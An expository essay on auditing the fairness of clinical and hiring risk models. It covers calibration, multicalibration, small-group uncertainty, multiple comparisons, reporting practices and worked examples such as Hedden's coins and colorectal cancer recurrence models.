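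The auditor also has to decide what the score is for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable for a programme partly intended to save money. They also point out that such programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, and increase some other kinds of spending. Neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would benefit from a place in the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and a calibration check can't test that assumption.

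Accurate records can mislead too, if treatment has changed the outcome. Suppose doctors give an effective treatment more often to one group than to other patients with the same risk. Fewer people in that group will fall ill, so the model will seem to overestimate their risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) estimates what would have happened without treatment. It combines a model of outcomes in untreated patients with a model of who gets treated, and the estimates are reliable in large samples if either model is right.

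### Scores that are too coarse

Suppose the hospital also serves a group H, whose 1,000 members have the same true risks as group A and equally informative records. The model ignores those records and gives everyone in group H a score of 0.19. Since 19% of them fall ill, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But nobody's score meets the threshold of 0.3, so the hospital misses all 190 cases. If the model had used group H's records as it uses group A's, the hospital would have reached 80 of them.

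In an earlier example, every member of a group also scored 0.19, but the hospital had no information that could separate them. Calibration, AUC and the true positive rate are the same for both groups. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor would have to train another model on each group's records and see whether it could rank the members' risks.

Corbett-Davies and Goel use redlining to show how a lender could exploit this weakness. Redlining means refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, and it long excluded many Black Americans from mortgages. Suppose that Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, but Black applicants are more likely to live where defaults are common. A bank that scores people only by neighbourhood will have calibrated scores for both races. It will also reject Black applicants whose income and credit history show that they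 would probably repay, and can cite calibration in its defence.

The effect of a coarse score depends on the threshold. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 0.15, everyone in group H would get an offer, including the 500 people whose risk is only 10%. A lender could use the same method to favour a group by giving its riskiest members the group's low average score.

Calibration can't show why a developer left out useful information. The developer may have wanted to exclude people or save money, or nobody may have collected the information. Intent matters when assigning blame, but in each case the people who lose a place or a loan have the same reason to ask for a more informative score.

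### Errors hidden inside a calibrated group

A model can also be calibrated for the groups an auditor checks and badly wrong for others. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) gives an example in which everyone has a score of 8 out of 10, meaning a risk of 80%. The table shows how often people in each of the eight equal-sized groups have the outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
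| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% |

Each row averages 80%, so the scores are calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. But they are too low for men and too high for women.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter condition in *Multicalibration*. The developer chooses a large collection $\mathcal C$ of overlapping groups and a tolerance $\alpha$. A model is **multicalibrated** if, apart from combinations of group and score with too few people to matter,

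$$\big|E[Y-R\mid R=r,\ X\in S]\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every group } S\in\mathcal C\text{ and every score } r.$$

The collection can include every group that a simple rule picks out from the records, such as women under 30 with high blood pressure.

The algorithm starts with any model and searches for people in the same group with the same score whose average outcome differs from that score by more than $\alpha$. It changes their score to their average outcome and repeats until it finds no more such cases. Correcting a share $\mu$ of the population whose average error is $\delta$ lowers the model's mean squared error by $\mu\delta^2$. The process must end because the mean squared error can't fall below zero.

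In Hu's example, the collection contains men, women, Black people, white people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, and the tolerance is 0.05. The algorithm raises men's scores to 0.925 and lowers women's to 0.675. Among people who score 0.925, the outcome rate is 90% for Black people and 95% for white people, and the rates for the two ages are also 90% and 95%. Women's rates are also within 2.5 points of their score, so every gap is within the tolerance and the algorithm stops. But a 35-year-old Black man scores 0.925 although his risk is 80%. To correct that, the developer would have to add combinations of race, age and sex to the collection.

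Multicalibration can also reveal a coarse score. Everyone in group H scores 0.19, but the people whose records indicate a high risk fall ill 40% of the time. If the collection of groups includes one defined by those records, the algorithm will raise their scores. Multicalibration does not protect against bias in the recorded outcomes, because it adjusts scores to match them.

The value of the extra step depends on how good the model already is. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* that, under certain conditions, a model's calibration error within groups is limited by how far its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Ordinary training can therefore produce good group calibration without special adjustment.

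*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested multicalibration algorithms on tabular, image and language data. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. The algorithms helped more with poorly calibrated models and with large image and language models. A developer should therefore check for calibration errors within subgroups before applying these algorithms.

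Neher and Wolfson offer one such test, which doesn't require the auditor to choose the groups. It orders patients by a characteristic such as age, then compares the share of all cases that occur in patients below each age with those patients' share of the total predicted risk. If the largest gap is bigger than chance would explain, the method splits the patients at the age where that gap occurs and repeats the search within each part. In simulations, its false alarm rate was close to the intended level.

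When the test was applied to six models that predict death after a heart attack, age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. The test compares shares, so it would not split the patients if a model halved everybody's predicted risk. An auditor should therefore also check the overall average.

### Hedden's coins

These examples show that calibration isn't enough for fairness. Philosophers also disagree about whether fairness requires calibration or any other statistical criterion. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) considers eleven criteria and argues that none except calibration within groups can be necessary for fairness.

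The argument uses an algorithm that seems perfectly fair. Everyone receives a coin at random, with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label, uses that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It takes no account of the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. In Hedden's example, each room has 20 people and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

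| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 of 0.75 and 8 of 0.125 | 10 of 0.6 and 10 of 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, including equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The base rates are equal, so the known conflicts between criteria can't explain this. The violations occur because the coins in the first room are easier to predict. Hedden reasons that if a fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion. The algorithm satisfies the remaining criterion, calibration, because a coin labelled 0.6 has the same chance of landing heads in either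 room.

Hedden's argument is limited to whether predictions are unfair to people because of their group, and doesn't address whether the resulting decisions are just. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration is probably not enough to make predictions fair. But the argument seems to refute the claim that fair predictions always require equal error rates.

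The example is less helpful for judging a real model because it rules out two of the faults described above. The labels contain all the information there is, so the scores can't be too coarse, and everyone can see how a coin lands, so the recorded outcomes can't be biased. In a hospital's model, either fault could explain a higher false negative rate in one group.

### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) replies that the example involves an unusual kind of prediction. Someone can find a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times. A court can't release the same defendant many times, so it relies on what happened with similar defendants. Viganò and colleagues argue that judging people by others' behaviour fails to treat them as individuals, so it is wrong without a good enough reason. Even with such a reason, it may be fair only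 if the harm from mistakes is proportionate across groups, which might require equalized odds.

Viganò and colleagues compare two car insurers. One sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record, while the other uses data on people of the same age and sex. Many people would find the second insurer less fair, but that doesn't show that its error rates must be equal across groups. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which fairness criterion, if any, is necessary. They conclude only that Hedden's example doesn't rule out any of the criteria for predictions like the second insurer's.

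Hedden's second version of the example seems to answer them. In this version, people are randomly assigned to two rooms, and a calibrated algorithm predicts reoffending or loan default from their characteristics. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. The example applies to any calibrated algorithm of this kind, including those that learn from other people's data.

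A better reply, in my judgement of the arguments' relative strength, would be that rooms are not socially important.

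## Can the measures be trusted in small groups?

In the examples so far, Hedden's coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, and the hospital's patients fall ill exactly as often as their true risks imply. Real rates vary by chance, and they vary more in smaller groups. Auditors rarely have groups of equal size, because some groups are small in the population and others seldom appear in a service's records. Dividing people by two or three attributes at once makes the groups smaller still.

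*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives an example from the Adult dataset, American census records that researchers often use to test fairness methods. White people made up 86% of the test data, and American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band contained only one person.

Small groups cause two problems. Every measure is less certain, and some measures also come out too high on average.

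### How uncertain is a true positive rate?

The true positive rate depends only on a group's cases, so its uncertainty depends on how many cases there are. With $n_1$ cases, its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}},$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Suppose the hospital's model flags 17 of 40 cases in one group and 170 of 400 in another:

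| | 40 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Standard error | 7.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 27% to 58% | 38% to 47% |
| People needed at a base rate of 19% | about 210 | about 2,100 |

Ten times as many cases make the interval only about a third as wide. The gap between the two groups has a margin of error of 16 points because it combines the uncertainty from both. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, since the margin would still be 15 points even with 40,000 cases there.

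Rare outcomes make this worse. In the records that Wang and colleagues used to test PREVENT, 1.8% of patients had a cardiovascular event, so a group would need more than 2,200 patients to have 40 cases.

The formula also fails when a group has very few cases. If the model flags all 10 of a group's cases, the standard error is zero, which would mean the rate is known exactly. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in small samples, runs from 72% to 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a toolbox for auditing medical imaging models, uses it for this kind of rate.

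Some faults are large enough to see in a small sample. In a sample of only 210 members of group B, about 80 would fall ill, while the model would have predicted 40. The ratio of observed to expected cases would be 2, with a confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.3, so an auditor could be confident that the model underestimates the group's risk. The true positive rate in the same sample would be uncertain by 11 percentage points either way.

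### Why calibration error is higher in small groups

Expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between predicted and observed risk across bins, also tends to overstate miscalibration. Even if every score is right, the observed frequency in a bin will be a little above or below the predicted risk by chance. These deviations would cancel over many samples, but ECE uses only their size and not their direction, so they add up.

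Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding", because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. If the true error is zero and the estimate has standard error $\sigma$, the average absolute error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8\,\sigma.$$

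Group A's scores are exactly right, so its true ECE is zero. By this formula, a sample of 1,000 members would have an average ECE of about 0.016, and a sample of 100 would have one of about 0.05. The figure of 0.05 is higher than the true ECE of group C, which is 0.04 because its scores are wrong. An auditor who compared a small sample from group A with a very large one from group C would probably conclude that the model was worse calibrated for group A.

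Folding matters less when the true error is large, because chance seldom changes its sign. In one example from Sadatsafavi and colleagues, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, while one of 0.045 appears as 0.047. The model in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, was badly calibrated, which may explain why its average ECE fell only from 0.263 in samples of 50 to 0.240 in samples of 500.

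The bias can create an apparent racial disparity. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023), many calibration measures seemed to favour light-skinned over dark-skinned people, but the researchers found that the differences were spurious and came from the groups' unequal sizes.

### Debiasing and adaptive bins

Squared errors are easier to correct than absolute ones, because chance adds a known amount to them on average: the variance of the observed frequency. An auditor can estimate that amount in each bin and subtract it:

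$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\left[(\bar r_k-\bar y_k)^2-\frac{\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)}{n_k-1}\right].$$

The square root of this sum is the **debiased root mean square calibration error**. If the sum is negative, the auditor sets it to zero, which leaves a small upward bias.

The number of bins matters too, because more bins mean fewer people in each and more noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) proposes dividing people into equal-sized bins and using the largest number of bins for which observed risk still rises with the score. With too few people per bin, chance makes observed risk dip from one bin to the next, so a small group usually ends up with fewer bins than a large one.

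The search can lose detail. Observed risk in group C really falls, from 14% at a score of 0.1 to 13% at 0.2, so the search would reject three bins and merge the scores of 0.2 and 0.4. The auditor would then no longer see that the scores of 0.4 are correct.

Petersen and colleagues combined debiasing with adaptive bins and required at least ten people in each bin. They tested the combination on simulated people whose scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person's true risk equalled the score in one version and the square of the score in the other, where a score of 0.5 meant a risk of 0.25 and the true ECE was about 0.17. They drew 100 samples at each of several sizes.

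Ordinary ECE with 15 bins was much too high in small samples, especially when the scores were perfectly calibrated. Debiasing and adaptive bins each reduced this overestimation, and using both worked best.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer a correction for smoothed calibration curves, which have no bins. It shrinks the whole error curve by a single factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus random variation would produce the average error observed. In their simulations, this removed more bias than the three alternatives they tried, though it could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias.

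### Forty-one groups and few verdicts

Removing bias doesn't remove uncertainty, as Petersen and colleagues found when they applied their measure to data on young offenders in Catalonia. The data covered 4,652 young people who had completed an educational programme after a conviction, 34% of whom reoffended within five years. The researchers trained a model to predict reoffending from age, sex, area of origin, criminal record and details of the crime and programme.

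They set aside 20% of the records for testing, about 930 people, and formed groups from combinations of sex, age, area of origin and province. Only groups with at least 100 people in the test set counted, which left 41 overlapping groups. They measured uncertainty with the bootstrap, drawing 200 random samples from each group's own records, allowing repeats, and recalculating every measure each time.

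The model seemed reasonable overall, with an AUC above 0.7 and a debiased calibration error below 0.05. But the results for small groups were so uncertain that reliable statements about fairness were "near-impossible". In a group of 100 people with the average reoffending rate, only 34 reoffend, so a true positive rate of 50% would have a margin of error of 17 points. The same researchers could say more about their depression model, because each group had at least 2,000 people in the test set.

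They conclude that representing every group in the test data is at least as important as representing it in the training data. Sampling small groups more heavily is one way to represent them in the test data. Sutariya and Petersen built a test set of 1,757 chest X-rays, aiming for 35 positive images for each of 11 labels in each of five racial groups. The false positive rate for the label "no finding" differed significantly between groups, but the AUC did not. The ROC curves for Black and white patients were similar, but the same threshold fell at different points on them.

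With so few cases per label, a lack of significant AUC differences is weak evidence that the model ranks patients equally well in every group. Choosing images by outcome also changes the base rate, so a test set like this can't show whether predicted risks are right for ordinary patients.

### The smallest gap an audit can detect

An audit that finds no significant gap may mean that the groups are treated alike, or that it had too little data to tell. The **minimum detectable effect** helps to distinguish these. It is the smallest true gap that a test would find with a chosen probability, usually 80%. Roy and colleagues calculate it for the true positive rate as

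$$\text{MDE}=2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of cases in the smallest group, $p$ is a typical rate, which they set at 30%, and 2.8 is the multiplier for 80% power at the 5% significance level. With 40 cases the smallest detectable gap is 29 points, and with 400 it is 9 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,300 cases in each group, or nearly 7,000 people at the hospital's base rate of 19%.

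Roy and colleagues used the formula in their July 2026 stress test of KAISEN, their audit procedure. A computer program generated all the patients in the test, 12,000 for each of 16 diseases, with 15 social and demographic characteristics, so the gaps below describe the program and not any actual health system. Each gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

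| Characteristic | Average gap | Cases in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Employment | 0.18 | 65 | 0.22 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap between age groups was never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps at least three times as large, so the result isn't evidence that the model was fair to every age group. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was too small for the audit to detect reliably. The largest gap, 0.70, was between groups defined by both race and insurance. The smallest of these groups had three cases on average, and Roy and colleagues didn't test the gap for significance.

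The formula is only a rough guide to the smallest gap an audit can detect. The employment gap was below that minimum but still statistically significant for every disease. Two likely reasons are that the formula treats both groups as if they were the size of the smallest group, and that it ignores false positive rates, which are calculated from more people. The formula is still useful before an audit, when there may be time to collect more data.

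Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rejects 90% of people. If it rejected all 35 members of a group, the probability of this happening by chance would be $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%, which is just low enough to be significant in the paper's test. A group with fewer than 35 members could never show a significant disadvantage, even if the model rejected all of them.

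They also show that when auditors ignore group size, their findings can depend on how the data are split. They split the COMPAS records into training and test sets in 20 random ways and applied a common rule that any gap in favourable decisions above 10 points is unfair. The rule flagged unfairness for one small group in about half of the splits. With their own test, they consistently found too little evidence to decide. This result reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but it may not reassure the people in the group.

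### Many groups and many measures

If an auditor calculates five measures for each of 41 groups and tests each at the 5% level, about ten of the 205 results will be significant on average even if the model treats every group identically. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem.

Reporting only the largest gap causes a similar problem. Suppose five groups of 40 cases each have the same underlying true positive rate of 42.5%. The highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 18 points on average, by chance alone. With 20 such groups, they will differ by about 29 points. An auditor could wrongly conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across sexes just because there are more languages.

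Lum and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the rates vary between groups and subtracting the variation that chance would produce. Bootstrap intervals need a second correction because redrawing the sample adds more random variation. When the researchers simulated 100 groups with equal true performance, ordinary bootstrap intervals never included the correct value of zero in 1,000 attempts, while the corrected intervals included it over 99% of the time. In the Adult data, the differences in true positive rates by race and by age were significant before correction but not after.

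A developer or critic who wants a particular verdict can exploit all this. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe how such a person can test many attributes or calculate many measures, then report only the convenient results. They trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much healthcare people use, and compared groups on 134 yes-or-no attributes. On race, 4 of 12 measures suggested bias against white people and the other 8 suggested bias against Black people.

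The true positive rates of the racial groups differed by 12.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Meding and Hagendorff applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests (134). This widened the interval to include zero, so the gap was no longer significant. A gap of 8.4 points in how often the model predicted high use remained significant.

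Corrections for multiple testing can also hide a real problem. Most researchers are tempted to find an effect, but a company auditing its own model may prefer to find none. It could test 130 attributes that nobody cares about, correct for all of them, and make a real racial gap statistically insignificant. The best protection, which Meding and Hagendorff recommend, is to choose the groups and measures, justify them, and register the plan publicly before seeing the results. Ferrara and colleagues add that auditors should report every measure they tested.

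Auditors can also run fewer tests. Comparing 41 groups in pairs takes 820 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group once, with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. For example, they compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25. They then use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tests the strongest result at the full Bonferroni standard and relaxes the standard slightly for each result after that. This limits false alarms just as well as the plain Bonferroni correction but misses fewer real gaps.

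Petersen and colleagues prefer to report each group's measures with confidence intervals, rather than rely on significance tests, and to let an expert in the field decide which differences matter. This avoids turning uncertain evidence into a yes-or-no verdict, but it doesn't solve the problem of multiple comparisons, because anyone who scans 41 intervals for the most worrying one is still making 41 comparisons.

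### Letting the data choose the groups

An audit that chooses its groups in advance may miss other patients whom the model fails. The "unfairness tree", which Neher and Wolfson published in August 2026, searches for such patients by repeatedly splitting patients into groups in which the model's errors differ. To limit false alarms, it first shuffles the outcomes and predictions among patients 500 times to estimate how large a difference chance would produce, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of characteristics considered.

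In simulated samples of 1,000 patients, the method's false alarm rate was 4.8%, and it detected severe miscalibration 94% of the time. It was much weaker when miscalibration was slight, identifying the characteristics responsible only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson examined six heart attack models using data on 30,510 patients from an international trial. The models had similar AUCs, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and their overall calibration was generally good. But one of the more detailed models substantially underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the United States who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and whose treatment was slow to bring relief. It also overestimated risk for 5,993 American patients with less severe heart attacks. An audit by sex and race would probably have missed both groups, even though they were large.

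The researchers found different groups when they searched for differences in true positive rates or predictive values instead, so the auditor still has to choose a measure. The limit on false alarms applies to each split separately, not to the whole tree.

The size of the errors needs particular caution because the method selects groups partly for their large observed errors, some of which will be large by chance. Neher and Wolfson therefore excluded a fifth of the patients from the search and measured the errors again in that fifth. The pattern mostly held, and it was more stable when they ignored groups of fewer than 50 patients. This makes the results more credible, but it also means that the method, like the others, is least useful for the smallest groups.

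## What do audits report in practice, and what do fuller ones find?

Corrections for small groups matter only if researchers compare groups, and most who publish prediction models don't seem to. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) covers 23 widely cited papers on models of cardiovascular disease and 22 on models of severe or fatal COVID-19. The reviewers expected the COVID-19 papers to pay more attention to fairness, because fairness metrics were already well known when the pandemic began, but they found no fairness metrics in any of the 45 papers.

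That result depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. The reviewers list measures for yes-or-no decisions, such as equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. They describe comparisons of performance between groups, such as AUC by sex or race, as "somewhat common". So some researchers did look for differences, but they rarely discussed what those differences meant for fairness.

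The reviewers partly blame the omissions on a lack of diverse data. Of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, 13 drew more than half of their participants from one group. But this can't explain every omission. One of the papers used over nine million patient records, and although a little over 85% of those patients were white or had no recorded ethnicity, the rest probably numbered more than a million.

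Other reviews also found few fairness checks. Gao and colleagues cite one in which only 5% of studies using machine learning to identify patients' conditions from electronic health records assessed fairness. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites another in which fewer than a quarter of 20 studies reported any fairness metric. The paper also names equal opportunity and equalized odds as the most common definitions of fairness in clinical prediction, and both depend on a threshold.

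Researchers who use classification metrics don't always have a clinical reason for their threshold. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, describe a study of intensive care patients that compared false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5, chosen for demonstration. The rates were higher for older, Black and female patients, but a hospital that acted at a risk of 10% could find a different pattern. Another study, of surgery on American veterans, used the threshold that maximised the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is equivalent to maximising the Youden index.

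### Which measures do reviewers recommend?

The 2026 paper is the published version of the review by Matos and colleagues that criticised measures taken at a single threshold. They screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Of these, 33 depend on a threshold, and only 19 were designed specifically for health care. The table shows the number of metrics of each type and the review's advice on the main examples.

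| What the metric compares between groups | Number found | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone, without outcomes | 15 | Demographic parity: use with caution |
| Discriminative ability | 12 | AUC: recommended alongside a calibration measure. Cross-group AUC: inadvisable for now |
| Calibration | 5 | Calibration-in-the-large and expected calibration error: use with caution, alongside a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discriminative ability |
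| Overall error in the scores | 5 | Brier score (the average squared error): use with caution, not essential |
| Particular classification rates | 18 | True and false positive rates: use with caution and report together. Equalized odds: inadvisable |
| Summaries of the whole confusion matrix | 7 | Overall accuracy and balanced accuracy: inadvisable |
| Clinical utility | 1 | Subgroup net benefit: recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |

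Balanced accuracy is one minus the balanced error rate and, like it, can favour a flawed model over a correct one.

Matos and colleagues accept the two component rates of equalized odds but object to combining them into one figure. An auditor who reports both rates for each group avoids this problem.

The only metric of clinical utility is subgroup net benefit, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues proposed in a December 2025 paper in *Epidemiology*. Matos and colleagues consider it particularly relevant because it reflects the quality of decisions, but they want more evidence of how it behaves in practice.

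These verdicts are the reviewers' judgements, not the results of tests on data. The counts show how many metrics researchers have proposed or defined, not how often auditors use them. For example, 12 of the 63 metrics concern discriminative ability, but several of those are little-used variations on the AUC.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, give a much shorter list for assessing any medical prediction model. They recommend four things as essential:

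- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with decision curve analysis
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome

Decision curve analysis plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds and compares it with treating everybody and treating nobody. The plot of predicted risks can reveal scores that are too coarse. In one of the hospital's groups, everyone scores 0.19, so the plot shows a single spike.

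The list doesn't include the true positive rate or any other single classification rate. An auditor can produce all four items for each group, although the list wasn't written specifically for fairness audits. In the 2025 version of their review, Matos and colleagues call separate calibration plots and decision curves for each group "fundamental". Ben Van Calster and Gary Collins worked on both the list and the review, so the review's agreement with the list is not independent confirmation.

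Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline on reporting studies of clinical prediction models, researchers should describe any methods they used to address fairness and explain why they used them. They should also report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. But the guideline doesn't specify which fairness measures to use, and Matos and colleagues note that guidelines like this one treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity". Researchers could probably follow it by reporting the AUC for men and women, without checking whether the predicted risks are accurate for either group.

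### Equal performance or a minimum for everyone?

Most fairness metrics measure a gap between groups, and a gap of zero counts as fair. Matos and colleagues argue that developers should instead make sure a model performs acceptably in every group. They point out that the same gap can mean different things. AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 differ by as much as AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, but in the second case the model is not much better than guessing for one group.

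Setting a minimum standard for each group also removes the incentive to make one group's predictions worse, because doing so can't help another group reach the minimum. A developer who only has to close the gap between groups can do it by worsening predictions for the group that has the better ones, as happened when researchers forced equal error rates on models for prescribing statins.

The hospital example suggests that one minimum isn't enough. Suppose the hospital requires the model to do more good than harm in every group, so net benefit must be above zero. At the threshold of 0.3, the results per 1,000 people are:

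| | Group A | Group B, original scores | Group B, corrected scores | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | 29 | 143 | 186 | −14 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Group D correctly fails. Group B passes easily with its original scores, although the hospital overlooks 300 people it should help. If the hospital also required a ratio of observed to expected cases between 0.8 and 1.25, group B would fail that standard and group D would pass it, so the hospital needs both standards to find both faults.

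A group can also fall below a minimum standard by chance. Suppose a hospital requires a true positive rate of at least 75%, and a model's true rate is 80% in each of 20 groups. If the test data include 40 cases from each group, about three groups will fall below the minimum by chance. Matos and colleagues give a similar warning about metrics that focus on the worst-served group, since that group may look worst only because it is small.

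Auditors also have reason to keep checking gaps after every group has reached the minimum. Matos and colleagues accept that it may still be a problem if one group benefits less than the others, and they add that this group may be the first to suffer when a model becomes less accurate over time. For example, in the study of American veterans, researchers built models with data from 2013 and followed their performance for ten years. The model for pneumonia after surgery lost more accuracy for Black patients than for white patients, so the gap between them grew.

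Someone also has to choose the minimum, and Matos and colleagues give no number. They want patients, carers, clinicians and policymakers from the affected populations to help define fairness. That seems sensible, because an acceptable miss rate depends on how much harm a missed case causes and what care people would receive without the model.

### An audit without outcomes

Some audits don't use outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

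The city's rules specify the calculation. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor works out the share of each group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which is the share of each group with a score above the median for everyone. Dividing by the highest rate in any group gives the **impact ratio**:

$$\text{impact ratio}(g)=\frac{\text{rate}(g)}{\max_h\,\text{rate}(h)}.$$

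Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The law doesn't set a pass mark, but readers may compare the results with the "four-fifths rule" from federal guidelines on hiring, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. According to Matos and colleagues, that rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent American law on disparate impact, which concerns apparently neutral policies that harm a protected group.

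Suppose a hiring tool gives applicants the original scores from the hospital example, with each score now estimating the chance that an applicant will do the job well. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 0.3. The tool selects 20% of each group, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1 by either method. The audit would miss that group B applicants' true chance of doing the job well is twice their score, and that the employer overlooks 300 of them who score 0.2 but have a 40% chance.

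If the developer corrected the scores, the tool would select 20% of group A and 50% of group B. Group A's impact ratio would be 0.4, and the scoring rates would give the same result. The audit would therefore find a large gap that it didn't find with the inaccurate scores.

The scoring rate can also miss differences at the top of the list. Two groups can have equal shares above the median even if nearly all of the highest scorers belong to one of them. An employer that interviews only the top 5% would then interview almost nobody from the other group.

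Still, there are good reasons for the law's approach. Employers don't find out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so an auditor usually can't calculate a true positive rate or check the calibration of low scores. Managers' ratings of the people they hired may also be biased. An auditor can calculate selection rates without any data on job performance, and a very low impact ratio gives an employer reason to investigate. But the ratio can't show whether the cause is a fault in the tool, a difference in qualifications or a difference in who applied.

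### Colorectal cancer: four models and several winners

Audits that use several measures can reach a different verdict with each one. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested whether leaving race and ethnicity out of a model makes it fairer. Doctors could use such a model after surgery to decide how closely to monitor patients for recurrence.

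The data covered 4,230 patients in a large Southern California health system who had surgery between 2008 and 2013. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of white patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 13.8% of Black patients.

Khor and colleagues built four models. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect depend on cancer stage. The third let the effect of every characteristic vary with race and ethnicity, and the fourth was fitted separately to each group.

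The threshold for flagging a patient was a 5% risk of recurrence, so one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 patients monitored closely without need. For each measure, the gap between groups was the best-served group's result minus the worst-served group's. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients whose cancer doesn't return.

| Gap between groups | Race left out | Race included | All effects vary by race | Separate models |
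|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.073 | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
| False positive rate (points) | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| False negative rate (points) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Positive predictive value (points) | 7.1 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Negative predictive value (points) | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would choose separate models for each racial group, because their false negative rates are closest across groups. One who checked only false positive rates would choose the model that leaves race out. An auditor who used the AUC or either predictive value would choose the model that includes race and lets its effect vary only with stage.

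That model was also better calibrated. The model without race had a calibration slope of 1.51 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), so it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Including race brought the slope to 1.09. The more flexible model was poorly calibrated for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients, with a slope of 0.58, and the separate models had similar problems. An auditor who looked only at equal opportunity would therefore have chosen one of the worst-calibrated models.

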